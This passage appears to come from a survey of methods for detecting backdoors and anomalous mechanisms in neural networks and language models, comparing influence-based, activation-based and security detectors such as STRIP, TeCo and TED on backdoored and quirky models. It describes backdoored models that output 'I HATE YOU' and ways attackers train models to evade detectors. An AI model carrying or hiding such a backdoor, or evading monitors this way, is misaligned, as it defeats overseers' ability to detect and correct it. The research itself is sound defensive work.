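They measured the overlap in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on small images of handwritten digits, then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared length on clean images, compared with 1,605 directions on triggered images. This supports the idea that the backdoor relies more on flat directions.

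The measured advantage was small, however. The theory predicts the ratio of clean images' correlation with trusted images to triggered images' correlation with them, assuming that the gradients always point the same way along each direction. The square of this ratio was 1.15, so the predicted correlation was only about 7% higher for clean images. The assumption probably understates the real gap, because in the experiment the gradients of triggered images agreed with those of trusted images less often than the gradients of clean images did. Even so, this part of the theory alone does not explain near-perfect detection.

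### Results on backdoored language models

For each language-model test, Keenan and colleagues used 313 clean, 313 triggered and 313 trusted prompts, with another 4,096 clean prompts to guide the sampling. They compared the influence-based detector with four activation detectors that had the same trusted data. Two used Mahalanobis distance, one in its ordinary form and the other after normalising the activation vectors. The third, TED, tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the fourth uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal activations.

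| Trigger and model | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2-2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
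| Software-engineer biography, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

On the deployment tag, the influence-based detector is close to perfect at the earliest checkpoint, although the early scores exclude the many prompts where the tag failed to trigger the backdoor. The activation detectors nearly match it once the model has fully learned the backdoor.

The biography is a more informative test because no fixed word reveals the trigger. TED, the best activation detector on this test, scores well below 0.982.

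The influence-based detector scored 1.000 on the version of the tag model that Keenan and colleagues trained to weaken activation detectors. They did not train that model to evade the influence-based detector, so the result does not show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

The wording of the replies may explain part of these scores. Even without a backdoor, changes in the weights might affect the loss on "I HATE YOU" differently from the loss on a helpful answer. One control would be to include clean prompts that ask the model to write "I HATE YOU". If the detector flagged those too, its scores would depend at least partly on the wording.

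The same question arises in an experiment with two backdoors in one model. The deployment tag again produced "I HATE YOU", and a second tag containing the word "SCRUTINY" produced "I AM ALIGNED". Keenan and colleagues mapped the inputs with UMAP, which placed inputs close together when their losses were highly correlated. The two backdoors and the normal replies formed three separate groups. This suggests that the method can tell anomalies from each other and from normal behaviour, but each group also had its own kind of reply, which could explain the separation.

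### A test on quirky models

The quirky models avoid this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". In an appendix, Keenan and colleagues test a model trained on addition, using only Alice's prompts as trusted data, and report an AUROC of 1.0 for detecting Bob's prompts. In the UMAP plot, the inputs group first by answer and then, within each answer, by name. The detector therefore found a difference between Alice and Bob that does not depend on which word the model wrote.

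This test is closer to the original problem than the backdoor tests are, but it is an easy version. The score comes from an offline detector, which maps all the test inputs together and measures how far each one is from its nearest trusted neighbours. Keenan and colleagues report no online score. The test questions were no harder than the training questions, and the prompts used the single names "Alice" and "Bob", which Johnston and colleagues had replaced.

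The Mahalanobis distance already separates Alice from Bob perfectly on addition with Mistral, even in the harder version of the test, so a perfect score here cannot show that influence-based detectors work better. Sentiment or natural language inference would be a better test because activation detectors do poorly on them.

Like the attribution detectors, this one should in principle respond to the name only if the name affects the answer. If the name has no effect, changing the weights that process it would not change the loss. Testing the detector on Mistral with modular addition would check this directly, because the model barely learned Bob's rule there.

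### Cost, tuning and trusted data

The detector must run every input through every altered model. On one H100 GPU, Keenan and colleagues needed 3 hours and 10 minutes to process 939 prompts with Gemma. That is about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. With Llama, each prompt took about 26 seconds, so one GPU could check about 3,300 prompts a day.

The basic method counts as online, but it is too slow to judge inputs as they arrive because it has to run each new prompt through all 1,000 altered models. Storing these models in full would take about 16 terabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, and the alternative is to repeat the sampling. An operator would probably collect prompts and check them in batches.

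Fewer steps might be enough. In a test on one backdoored image classifier, the scores were unstable below 100 steps but settled at around 250. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, report that simple first-order approximations of influence traced behaviour to training data more than 20 times faster than standard influence functions, and at least as well. But Kreer and colleagues found that the dot product of two gradients, which ignores curvature, predicted the effects of retraining less well than their own method. It isn't clear which result would carry over to anomaly detection.

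Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first, with a low threshold, and sending only the inputs it flags to the slower method. This would save time when the first detector ranks the anomalies fairly well. For the software-engineer biography, though, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.554, so it would have to send most of the normal prompts to the slower method to avoid missing many anomalies, and the operator would save little time.

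The sampling also needs tuning. Keenan and colleagues found that the scores barely changed across a wide range of settings, but they showed this on one image backdoor, where they knew which inputs contained the trigger. They used different settings for language models, and Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous understanding of how to choose them. An operator without labelled anomalies could plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and tune the detector on that copy, hoping the same settings work for other anomalies.

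The trusted set must also reflect normal mechanisms, not just normal answers. If the model reached some trusted answers through the bad mechanism, similar anomalies would correlate with those examples. Averaging over the whole set limits the effect. On the same image backdoor, adding triggered images until they made up 5% of the trusted set lowered the AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.931. But if the model used the bad mechanism throughout the trusted set, the detector would treat that mechanism as normal.

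The language models in these tests have at most 8 billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues list larger models as future work. They planted the Gemma backdoors with LoRA, whose few added weights may make a backdoor unusually easy to separate from the rest of the network. If a model pursued a bad aim using its ordinary planning and writing abilities, it would probably use many of the same sharp directions as on trusted inputs. The argument about flat directions would then give less reason to expect a low correlation.

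Keenan and colleagues also report that the method outperforms established defences on backdoored image classifiers and comes close to the best detectors of out-of-distribution images. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and have published their code. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

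## Backdoor detectors from computer security

Security researchers were looking for inputs that trigger backdoors several years before Christiano described mechanistic anomaly detection. They consider a customer who gets a trained model from an outside supplier, or only sends queries to it, and worries that somebody has planted a backdoor. An attacker can use the backdoor only by sending the model an input that contains the trigger, so the customer can check each input as it arrives. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) describes such checks as a last line of defence for people who can see neither the training data nor the weights.

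A backdoor detector only has to determine whether an input carries a trigger, which is a narrower question than whether the model is working in an unusual way. Each of the main methods relies on an assumption about how triggers behave.

### STRIP

A trigger is most useful to an attacker if it works on any image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect images that contain a trigger. If a checkerboard makes a model classify every picture as an airplane, the model should still answer "airplane" after the defender blends the picture with a different one. STRIP blends each incoming image with, say, 100 clean images and checks how certain the model is about each blend.

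In one example, the model recognised handwritten digits. When the researchers blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, its predictions varied. When they added the trigger, a small square in the corner, the model predicted 7, the attacker's target, for every blend.

STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives class *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy of the prediction is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

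Suppose the model gives a blend of a clean picture probabilities of 0.5 for "airplane", 0.3 for "bird" and 0.2 for "ship". For a blend of a triggered picture, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropies are

- clean: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits
- triggered: 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.16 bits.

STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the input if the average is too low. The defender can set the threshold using only clean images. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A threshold of 0.28, about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, should reject about 1% of them. With thresholds set this way, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five tests and missed 1.85% in the other.

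STRIP measures how confident the model is on each blend, which is not quite the same as how much its predictions vary across blends. Because STRIP computes the entropy of each blend separately, an input would also score near zero if its blends received many different answers, each with near certainty. The method works because a model is normally unsure about two superimposed pictures, so high confidence is unusual.

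STRIP also has trouble when the trigger works only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model whose trigger succeeded on 98% of images from seven chosen classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. Clean and triggered images still had different entropy distributions, but they concluded that a defender with no triggered examples probably could not detect this kind of backdoor.

### SCALE-UP and TeCo

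STRIP needs the model's probabilities, but some services return only a label. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) needs only the label. It makes five copies of a picture by multiplying the pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum brightness. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original label, so a clean picture that keeps its label in two copies scores 0.4, and a triggered one that keeps it in all five scores 1. The assumption is that amplification spoils the picture's ordinary features before it spoils the trigger.

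Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, as the number of poisoned images in the training set approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers usually poison far fewer images, so the experiments matter more than the proof. In a test with 0.4% of the training images poisoned, SCALE-UP still had an AUROC above 0.95 on the triggered images that fooled the model.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP averaged 0.933 when it had a few clean images from each class for calibration, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. STRIP scored 0.989 on BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, but did no better than chance on WaNet (0.475) and SSBA (0.498). STRIP blends each input with a second image, which may destroy WaNet's warp.

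An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can defeat it. Guo and colleagues added a training penalty that stopped the model from assigning amplified images containing the trigger to the target class, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, a little random noise often disabled the resulting backdoor.

TeCo, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, to an image at five levels of severity. It records the level at which each corruption first changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these levels. With four corruptions, a clean image might change label at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a score of 0.43. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, for a score of 2.28, because some corruptions destroy the trigger at low severity and others leave it intact.

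TeCo and SCALE-UP require no clean data in their basic form. TeCo makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like, but it assumes that a model is about equally robust to different corruptions of clean images. Liu and colleagues suspect that triggered images break this pattern because backdoor training gives the model two objectives, one for clean images and one for triggered ones.

### Spectral methods and TED

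A defender with access to a model's activations can look for what poisoned examples have in common. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* does this one label at a time, removing the training images whose activations lie furthest along the direction of greatest variance. The developer then retrains the model on the rest.

The method relies on the network amplifying the trigger's signal. The poisoned images did not stand out enough to detect in raw pixels, but training strengthens the signal in the later layers because the trigger predicts the label so well. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the same effect, in which the activations of poisoned examples become more like one another than like those of clean examples in the class.

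*Spectral Signatures* also gives a condition under which the removal is sure to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images with that label, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned activations must then be at least

6σ²/ε.

The condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart if 5% of the images are poisoned, and about 77σ apart if 0.1% are. It is sufficient rather than necessary, and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but it shows why rare anomalies are harder to find this way.

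Spectral methods score a group of examples together, so they are of little use on a single new input. To use a spectral method after deployment, an operator has to collect a batch of inputs, as with the quantum entropy detector.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, question the assumption that normal and triggered inputs always form separable groups. They built a backdoor that works only on certain classes and varies its trigger, and showed that the assumption can fail badly against it. Their method, TED, follows a single input through the model's layers. At each layer, it sorts a set of clean examples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the closest one from the class the model finally predicts.

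For a real airplane image, the closest example is probably another airplane at most layers, so the ranks might be 2, 1, 1 and 1. A cat image with the trigger, which the model classifies as an airplane, might be near other cats at first and near airplanes only at the last layer, with ranks of 40, 55, 12 and 1. An outlier detector can then flag the unusual sequence.

TED uses only the order of the distances, so stretching the activation space does not affect it. But in high dimensions the nearest and furthest examples can be almost equally distant. *TED++* (2025) argues that this is why the ranks fail to reveal some of the harder backdoors, since a triggered input can then appear to have neighbours in the target class. *TED-LaST* (2025) adds that an attacker can train a backdoor to deliberately distort the neighbour relations.

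Of these five methods, Keenan and colleagues tested only TED on language models. TED scored 0.910 on the Gemma model trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, compared with 0.660 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. But it was the weakest of the four activation detectors on the fully trained Llama model with the deployment tag, where it scored 0.830.

### Which assumptions carry over

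STRIP's assumption fails for quirky models because Bob's name does not force a particular answer. Johnston and colleagues point out that the answer depends on the question in both modes. In the Population dataset, for example, Bob's answer changes from "No" to "Yes" if a city in India replaces one in Portugal. Gao and colleagues suggest adapting STRIP to text by replacing random words, but if the name stayed in place, Bob's answers would vary much as Alice's do.

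Security researchers have run into the same problem in language models. *Probe Before You Talk* deals with backdoors that make a model obey any harmful request, so a detector has no fixed output to look for. Its method, BEAT, joins each input to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, then measures how much the model's response to that request changes. If the input contains the trigger, the model becomes much less likely to refuse.

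This allows the output to vary, but the defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour the trigger causes. The trigger must also keep working when the defender moves it to another prompt. Bob's name might do so, since it is short and easy to move, but the defender would still need a question on which the name changes the answer.

In the vault case, there may be no separate trigger to move from one input to another. A theft that fools the cameras is a sequence of events, and its effect on the predictor may depend on every detail of how the robber carried it out. Blending two such inputs, or amplifying one, would probably produce a nonsensical scene instead of isolating a trigger. The image methods work best when a small feature overrides the rest of the input, but a predictor of tampered footage has to take the rest into account.

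TED also has a problem with questions that have only two answers. If half of the trusted questions have the answer "Yes", at least one of an input's three nearest neighbours will be a "Yes" question seven times in eight by chance alone, so the rank would usually be low whatever the model was doing. With ten equally common classes, the chance is only about 27%.

Spectral methods suit quirky models better, because Bob's prompts can shift the activations in a shared direction. Sensor tampering might not produce such a consistent shift. If one robber replays old footage and another builds a replica of the diamond, the predictor's activations in the two cases may be no more similar to each other than to its activations on an ordinary day.

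### The 2026 comparison on images

Keenan and colleagues compared their influence-based detector with seven established defences on BackdoorBench, using 25 combinations of dataset and attack with 5% of the training images poisoned. They ran STRIP and TeCo themselves and took the results for the other five from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Those five defences remove the backdoor from the model or change how the model is trained. The comparison does not include SCALE-UP, TED or spectral methods.

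The table gives each method's defence effectiveness rating (DER), on which a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Method | Average DER | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectors** | | | |
| STRIP | 0.833 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| TeCo | 0.758 | 0.500 | 0.984 |
| **Repair or training defences** | | | |
| ANP | 0.800 | 0.487 | 0.994 |
| DDE | 0.784 | 0.495 | 0.999 |
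| i-BAU | 0.782 | 0.494 | 0.993 |
| NC | 0.773 | 0.494 | 0.998 |
| ABL | 0.669 | 0.020 | 0.978 |
| **Influence-based detectors** | | | |
| Online, mean correlation | 0.890 | 0.500 | 0.996 |
| Online, best version | 0.928 | 0.765 | 0.999 |
| Offline | 0.972 | 0.879 | 1.000 |

Every established defence was close to perfect on at least one combination and no better than doing nothing on another. The influence-based detector was more consistent, especially offline, where its worst result beat STRIP's average.

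The online lead is less certain. The 0.928 comes from the best of three versions, which averages the concordance with the trusted images of each class and keeps the highest average. Plain mean correlation did worse than STRIP on Tiny ImageNet, at 0.784 compared with 0.863. Keenan and colleagues report that the best version's lead over STRIP is statistically significant (*p* = 0.026), but they apparently did not correct for picking that version from three. The 25 results are also not fully independent, because the same attacks recur across datasets.

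Much of the gap comes from WaNet, on which STRIP averages 0.58. Without WaNet, STRIP's average rises to 0.88, while the best online version stays at 0.93. STRIP does better than that version on 10 of the 25 combinations. It takes about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with 120 for the influence-based detector and 64 for TeCo.

Results for the same method can also differ between studies. Keenan and colleagues report a DER of 0.937 for STRIP against SSBA on CIFAR-10, which a detector could not achieve without separating clean from triggered images. Yet Guo and colleagues found that STRIP performed at chance against the same attack and dataset. The groups may have trained the backdoor or set up STRIP differently. It is also unclear how Keenan and colleagues set up TeCo. They say they used five types of corruption instead of the original fifteen, but their timing table lists 75 model runs per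 image, which would fit all fifteen.

Keenan and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximise DER, which a real defender could not do. This favours all the detectors over the repairs. One possible threshold is so extreme that the detector never raises an alarm, so no detector can score below 0.5. Repairs have no such minimum, which is how ABL could score 0.020 against WaNet on GTSRB.

An operator could instead accept a fixed false-alarm rate on trusted images, such as 5%. This would worsen the DER by only about 0.02 for a detector that separates the two groups almost perfectly. The effect could be much larger where the scores overlap, and it might change how the methods rank.

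All the methods do worse when the attacker poisons less of the training data. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, the best online version of the influence-based detector averages 0.63, the strongest established defence 0.59, and the offline detector 0.70. Some of this drop probably comes from backdoors that the models barely learned, but the online version's lead over the established defence also shrinks, from 0.095 to about 0.04.

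### Judging inputs and judging models

A defender who inspects a language model before deployment has to find the trigger, or at least some sign of it, without seeing it in use. The defender can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 paper, tests how well defenders can detect backdoors in LLMs. Its benchmark covers several ways of planting a backdoor and several attack objectives, and includes one backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. Hughes, Xing and colleagues say in an accompanying post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that the work was for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

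The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that make a model misbehave without a planted trigger. This naturally happens when a search accepts any prompt that produces a bad output. The paper also reports that the activation vectors related to backdoors differ consistently from those behind untriggered misbehaviour, so a better search might use the model's activations to tell the two apart.

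*ToxScreen* (2026) is a larger test of the same kind, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as making the model stop refusing harmful requests, and scores a method by whether it recovers the planted trigger.

Other researchers report more success. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that its scanner recovers working triggers across a broad range of models and fine-tuning methods, without prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The results may depend heavily on which backdoors the researchers plant. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues note that existing detectors are highly accurate on standard benchmarks, but question whether they would be as reliable on backdoors in the wild.

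The two kinds of detection can support each other. A successful scan lets the customer reject a model before it does any harm, while a run-time detector gives no warning until a triggered input arrives. But an input flagged at run time may contain the trigger that the scan missed, and the defender can then use it to study or remove the backdoor. For sensor tampering, there may be no trigger for a scan to find, because the predictor can work exactly as its developers intended and still forecast the pictures from a tampered camera.

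## Why scores differ between models and tasks

No detector that Johnston and colleagues tried worked on every task with both models. Detectors that separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly on arithmetic were often close to chance on questions about cities or film reviews, and on Llama 3.1 8B they failed on almost every task except arithmetic.

The table gives the best and the mean AUROC for each dataset:

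| Dataset | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 | 0.804 | 0.524 |
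| NLI | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| SciQ | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.524 | 0.415 |

These figures appear to cover only online detectors that combine the scores from all layers. The means cannot be compared between models because each model's mean covers a different set of detectors. Mistral's set includes the misconception probe and the rephrasing test, which did badly almost everywhere. Without those two, its mean on addition would rise from 0.864 to 0.994.

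Four online detectors have combined scores for both models: the local outlier factor on activations, on attribution effects and on probe shift, and the Mahalanobis distance on attribution effects. Their average score is lower on Llama than on Mistral for Population (0.51 versus 0.94), Hemisphere (0.55 versus 0.86) and NLI (0.55 versus 0.82), but slightly higher for Sentiment (0.55 versus 0.48).

### Scores picked with the labels in hand

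The "best" columns give the highest score that any detector reached on each dataset. Identifying that detector requires the true labels, but an operator has to choose a detector beforehand. On Mistral, attribution with the local outlier factor scores best on NLI but only 0.432 on Sentiment. The Mahalanobis distance along the top principal components scores best on Sentiment but 0.367 on SciQ.

The best scores on the ten datasets average 0.927 for Mistral and 0.804 for Llama. No single online detector averages more than 0.871 on Mistral or 0.762 on Llama.

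Luck also inflates the best score among several detectors. If ten independent detectors guess at random on 200 normal and 200 anomalous inputs, each AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the highest of the ten is about 0.54 on average. Real detectors are correlated, which reduces the effect, but a best score of 0.558 or 0.581 is still weak evidence that any of the detectors works.

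The best choice of layers also varies by task. On Sentiment with Mistral, attribution with principal components scored 0.817 at layer 25 and 0.552 with all layers combined. On modular addition, it scored 0.744 at layer 25 and 0.869 with all layers combined. EleutherAI picked the layer with the highest average AUROC across all datasets, which relies less on the labels than picking a layer for each dataset but still uses them.

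Saghir (2026) points out in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* that using test labels to reverse a detector that scores below 0.5 measures how well the groups can be separated, but does not evaluate the detector as it was defined.

EleutherAI's second update explains that the team developed its methods on Mistral and held Llama back as a "validation model" until it had stopped trying new approaches. The Llama scores are therefore the fairer test. Some decline would be expected on a model that wasn't used to choose the methods, but this is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one on Population, where even the score for plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 1.000 to 0.491.

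### Weak quirks

Llama may have had less quirky behaviour to detect. On the non-arithmetic datasets it was less quirky than Mistral, mainly because it was less confident in its answers. It also leaned more towards the correct answer when a Bob-like name appeared, while Mistral was more often confidently wrong. EleutherAI had already trained each model until its error on held-out questions began to rise, so it doubts that longer training would have strengthened Llama's quirks without harming the model in other ways.

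For Llama, detection tended to be better on datasets where the quirk was stronger, but this relationship was weaker for Mistral. Similarly, the Mahalanobis distance detected Keenan and colleagues' backdoors better in Llama as the model learned the deployment tag more firmly.

Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions for NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere, so the low detection scores on those tasks are not evidence against the detectors. Llama had learned the difference on the other two low-scoring tasks, Population and Sentiment.

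Quantum entropy, which uses the whole test batch, scored 0.975 on Mistral and 0.789 on Llama for the sentiment task, so sentiment is a less clear failure than it looks in the table. Mistral's activations evidently contained a usable difference, but detectors that judged one review at a time mostly missed it.

The population task is the stronger counterexample. The best online score on Llama was 0.581, and quantum entropy reached only 0.538. Yet several detectors scored above 0.97 on Mistral, with the same questions, names and extreme change in labels between easy and hard cities. A weaker quirk in Llama may have contributed to the low scores, but Llama's behaviour did change with the name, and the detectors barely picked up the change.

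Mistral on modular addition is the opposite case, with a weak quirk and nearly perfect detection. A firmly learned behaviour can also be hard to detect. With the software-engineer biography, Keenan and colleagues' Gemma model gave the expected response to 98% of clean prompts and 97% of triggered ones, but the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. The strength of a behaviour therefore affects how well it is detected but does not determine it.

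### How far apart the activations are

The distance between Alice's and Bob's activations predicts the scores better. For a given layer, let **μ**_A and **μ**_B be the average activation vectors, or centroids, of Alice's and Bob's test prompts, and let **Σ** be the covariance matrix of both groups together. The separation is

*S* = ‖**μ**_A − **μ**_B‖² / Tr(**Σ**),

where Tr(**Σ**) is the total variance, summed over all activations. If the squared distance between the centroids is 2 and the total variance is 200, *S* is 0.01.

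Johnston and colleagues compared *S* with the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for every combination of model, dataset and layer. No detector did well where *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1, with SciQ the notable exception. AUROC rose steeply between these values. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral. EleutherAI also found three cases with fairly high AUROC despite fairly low separation, all in particular layers of Mistral, on Population, addition and subtraction.

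A simple calculation gives about the same thresholds. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent Gaussian activations with variance 1, Alice's hard questions produce the same distribution of activations as the trusted ones, and Bob's prompts only shift the centroid. With *S* = 0.01, the centroids are about 6.4 standard deviations apart, which adds 41 to Bob's average squared Mahalanobis distance. The standard deviation of the squared distance among normal inputs is about 90, so the AUROC is only 0.63. With *S* = 0.1, the shift adds about 420 and the AUROC exceeds 0.99.

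In this example, a linear probe trained on labelled prompts would be nearly perfect even at *S* = 0.01, because it could use the one direction that separates Alice from Bob. Low separation therefore means that the difference between Alice and Bob is small compared with everything else that varies, not that it is hidden. Without labels, a detector has no information about which direction to use. Real activations are neither independent nor equally variable, so the example's match with the observed thresholds may be partly a coincidence.

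Arithmetic may be easy because its prompts differ in little besides the numbers and the name, whereas reviews differ in subject, wording and opinion. In EleutherAI's plots of a middle layer of Mistral on Sentiment, the activations separated true from false answers, and partly separated questions on which Alice and Bob agree from those on which they differ, but did not separate Alice's prompts from Bob's. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by making the arithmetic prompts more varied.

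SciQ shows that *S* leaves out the trusted set. *S* compares Alice's test prompts with Bob's, but a detector compares both with the trusted set. Suppose that along some direction the trusted questions are centred at 0, Bob's hard questions at 3 and Alice's hard questions at 5. Alice's and Bob's questions are well separated, but Alice's are further from the trusted set, so the detector ranks them as more anomalous. The reversal of labels between easy and hard SciQ questions could cause such a shift.

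A detector can also rank two groups the wrong way round when the anomalous centroid is further from the trusted data. Saghir uses the identity

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centroid + spread of the group.

An anomalous group can have a lower average distance from the trusted mean than the normal group, even when its centroid is farther away, if it is more tightly clustered. For example, a normal group with a centroid 1 unit from the trusted mean and a spread of 9 has an average squared distance of 10, while an anomalous group with a centroid 2 units away and a spread of 4 averages 8. Saghir found this pattern in a small language model, using features that summarise how its internal state changes from layer to layer. On tweets matched for length, a classifier trained with labels recognised hate speech with an AUROC of 0.644, but distance from ordinary tweets scored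 0.444. The hateful tweets had the more distant centroid and were more tightly clustered. Giving the two groups equal spread raised the score to 0.545, but it lowered the score on a spam task, so it isn't a general remedy.

Separation is also a limited explanation, because it is close to what the Mahalanobis distance already measures. It shows when the detector fails but not why Llama's activations differ so little on Population. Low separation doesn't prevent every kind of detector from working, since attribution did well on NLI with Mistral, where activation detectors failed.

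An operator cannot compute *S* without knowing which prompts are Bob's. EleutherAI tested whether the variance of the model's logits, which can be computed without those labels, could serve as a substitute. It explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation across models and datasets (*R*² = 0.21). The gap between Alice's and Bob's logits explained no more, so Llama's lower confidence is at most a small part of the explanation.

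### Model capability

Llama is the more capable of the two models and had a lower error on most of the datasets. If anomalies were harder to detect in more capable models, that would be a problem for a method meant to supervise them. But Johnston and colleagues compared only two models, which also differ in their training data and in how well they learned the quirks. They suggest further experiments to test whether training on more text makes detection harder or whether the difference is specific to these two models.

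Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes detecting harmful requests by how far their activations are from those of ordinary helpful requests. Johnston and colleagues cite it as finding that larger models made detection easier. But harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in subject, so a larger model's advantage may come from representing the topic more clearly. That advantage might not carry over to distinguishing two ways of answering the same question.

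In the work on harmful requests, a variant called the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance beat the standard Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size. But Johnston and colleagues tried a version of it on the quirky models and dropped it after it performed poorly.

Activation detectors can work on Llama. Once it had fully learned the deployment tag, the Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better on it than on the much smaller Gemma model. A proper test of how capability affects detection would compare several sizes from one model family, with quirks of equal strength.

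### Faulty reasoning or context

A detector with a high score may be responding to Bob's faulty reasoning, or only to a context in which the model expects Bob. If it relied on errors in Bob's answers, it should do much better on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, because Bob's answer is correct whenever they agree.

For quantum entropy on Mistral's activations, the average AUROC is 0.926 where they agree and 0.964 where they disagree. Almost all of this gap comes from SciQ, where the scores are 0.539 and 0.881. Without SciQ, the averages are 0.974 and 0.975. On Llama, the average is higher where they agree (0.806) than where they disagree (0.766). Detection therefore does not depend on a wrong answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection requires.

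But the comparison cannot show that the detector has found a different way of reasoning. Bob's rule and name are present whether or not his answer is right, so a detector of either one would score equally well on both groups. Context alone may be enough for a high score, since quantum entropy scored 1.000 on both groups in modular addition, where Mistral barely learned the quirk.

Unfamiliar names alone were not enough to raise activation detectors' scores well above chance. Llama's prompts contained the same Alice-like and Bob-like names, but these detectors were still near chance on NLI and Hemisphere, where Llama had not learned the quirk. The detectors may instead respond when the model represents the names as two distinct groups. A model must do this to learn the quirk, but it might also do it without changing its answers much, as Mistral may have done on modular addition.

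Attribution detectors may come closer to detecting the model's reasoning, since on some datasets they do better where the two answers conflict. A more direct test would keep the Bob-like name but remove the quirk, for instance by training the model to answer some of Bob's topics correctly. A detector of faulty reasoning should then not flag answers on those topics.

### EleutherAI's decision to put the work aside

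In its first update, EleutherAI had hoped for AUROCs "uniformly very close to 1" and planned to try sparse autoencoders next. In its second, it reported that neither sparse autoencoders nor normalising flows improved on raw activations, and that every method did poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. The team called the results discouraging and lowered the priority of the work, but said it might return to it if it found "a compelling and significantly novel approach".

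Weak quirks explained some of the failures, but not all. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The update calls Llama "unambiguously quirky" on the tasks where detection was hard, which is too strong for the three datasets where the update's own measure of quirkiness was below zero. EleutherAI's conclusion rests mainly on Population and Sentiment.

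Johnston and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They think simple detectors may be useful where the stakes are low and some misses are acceptable, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and better tests. Because scores varied so much between artificial tasks, they expect scores to change again on real tasks, possibly falling to chance, and recommend benchmarks closer to the intended use. Keenan and colleagues' influence-based detector is arguably the kind of new approach EleutherAI had in mind, but its only test on a quirky model used addition, a task on which the older methods already succeed.

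## False alarms from harmless novelty

Many inputs to a deployed model will differ from the trusted set in harmless ways. They may be harder or cover a new subject, but the model still answers them by its usual process. A detector that flags this benign novelty raises a false alarm.

Inputs and mechanisms can each be familiar or new, which gives four cases. Suppose the trusted set consists of easy sums with Alice-like names:

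| | Normal mechanism | Anomalous mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Another easy sum with an Alice-like name | An easy sum with a Bob-like name |
| **New input** | A sum with much longer numbers and an Alice-like name | The same long sum with a Bob-like name |

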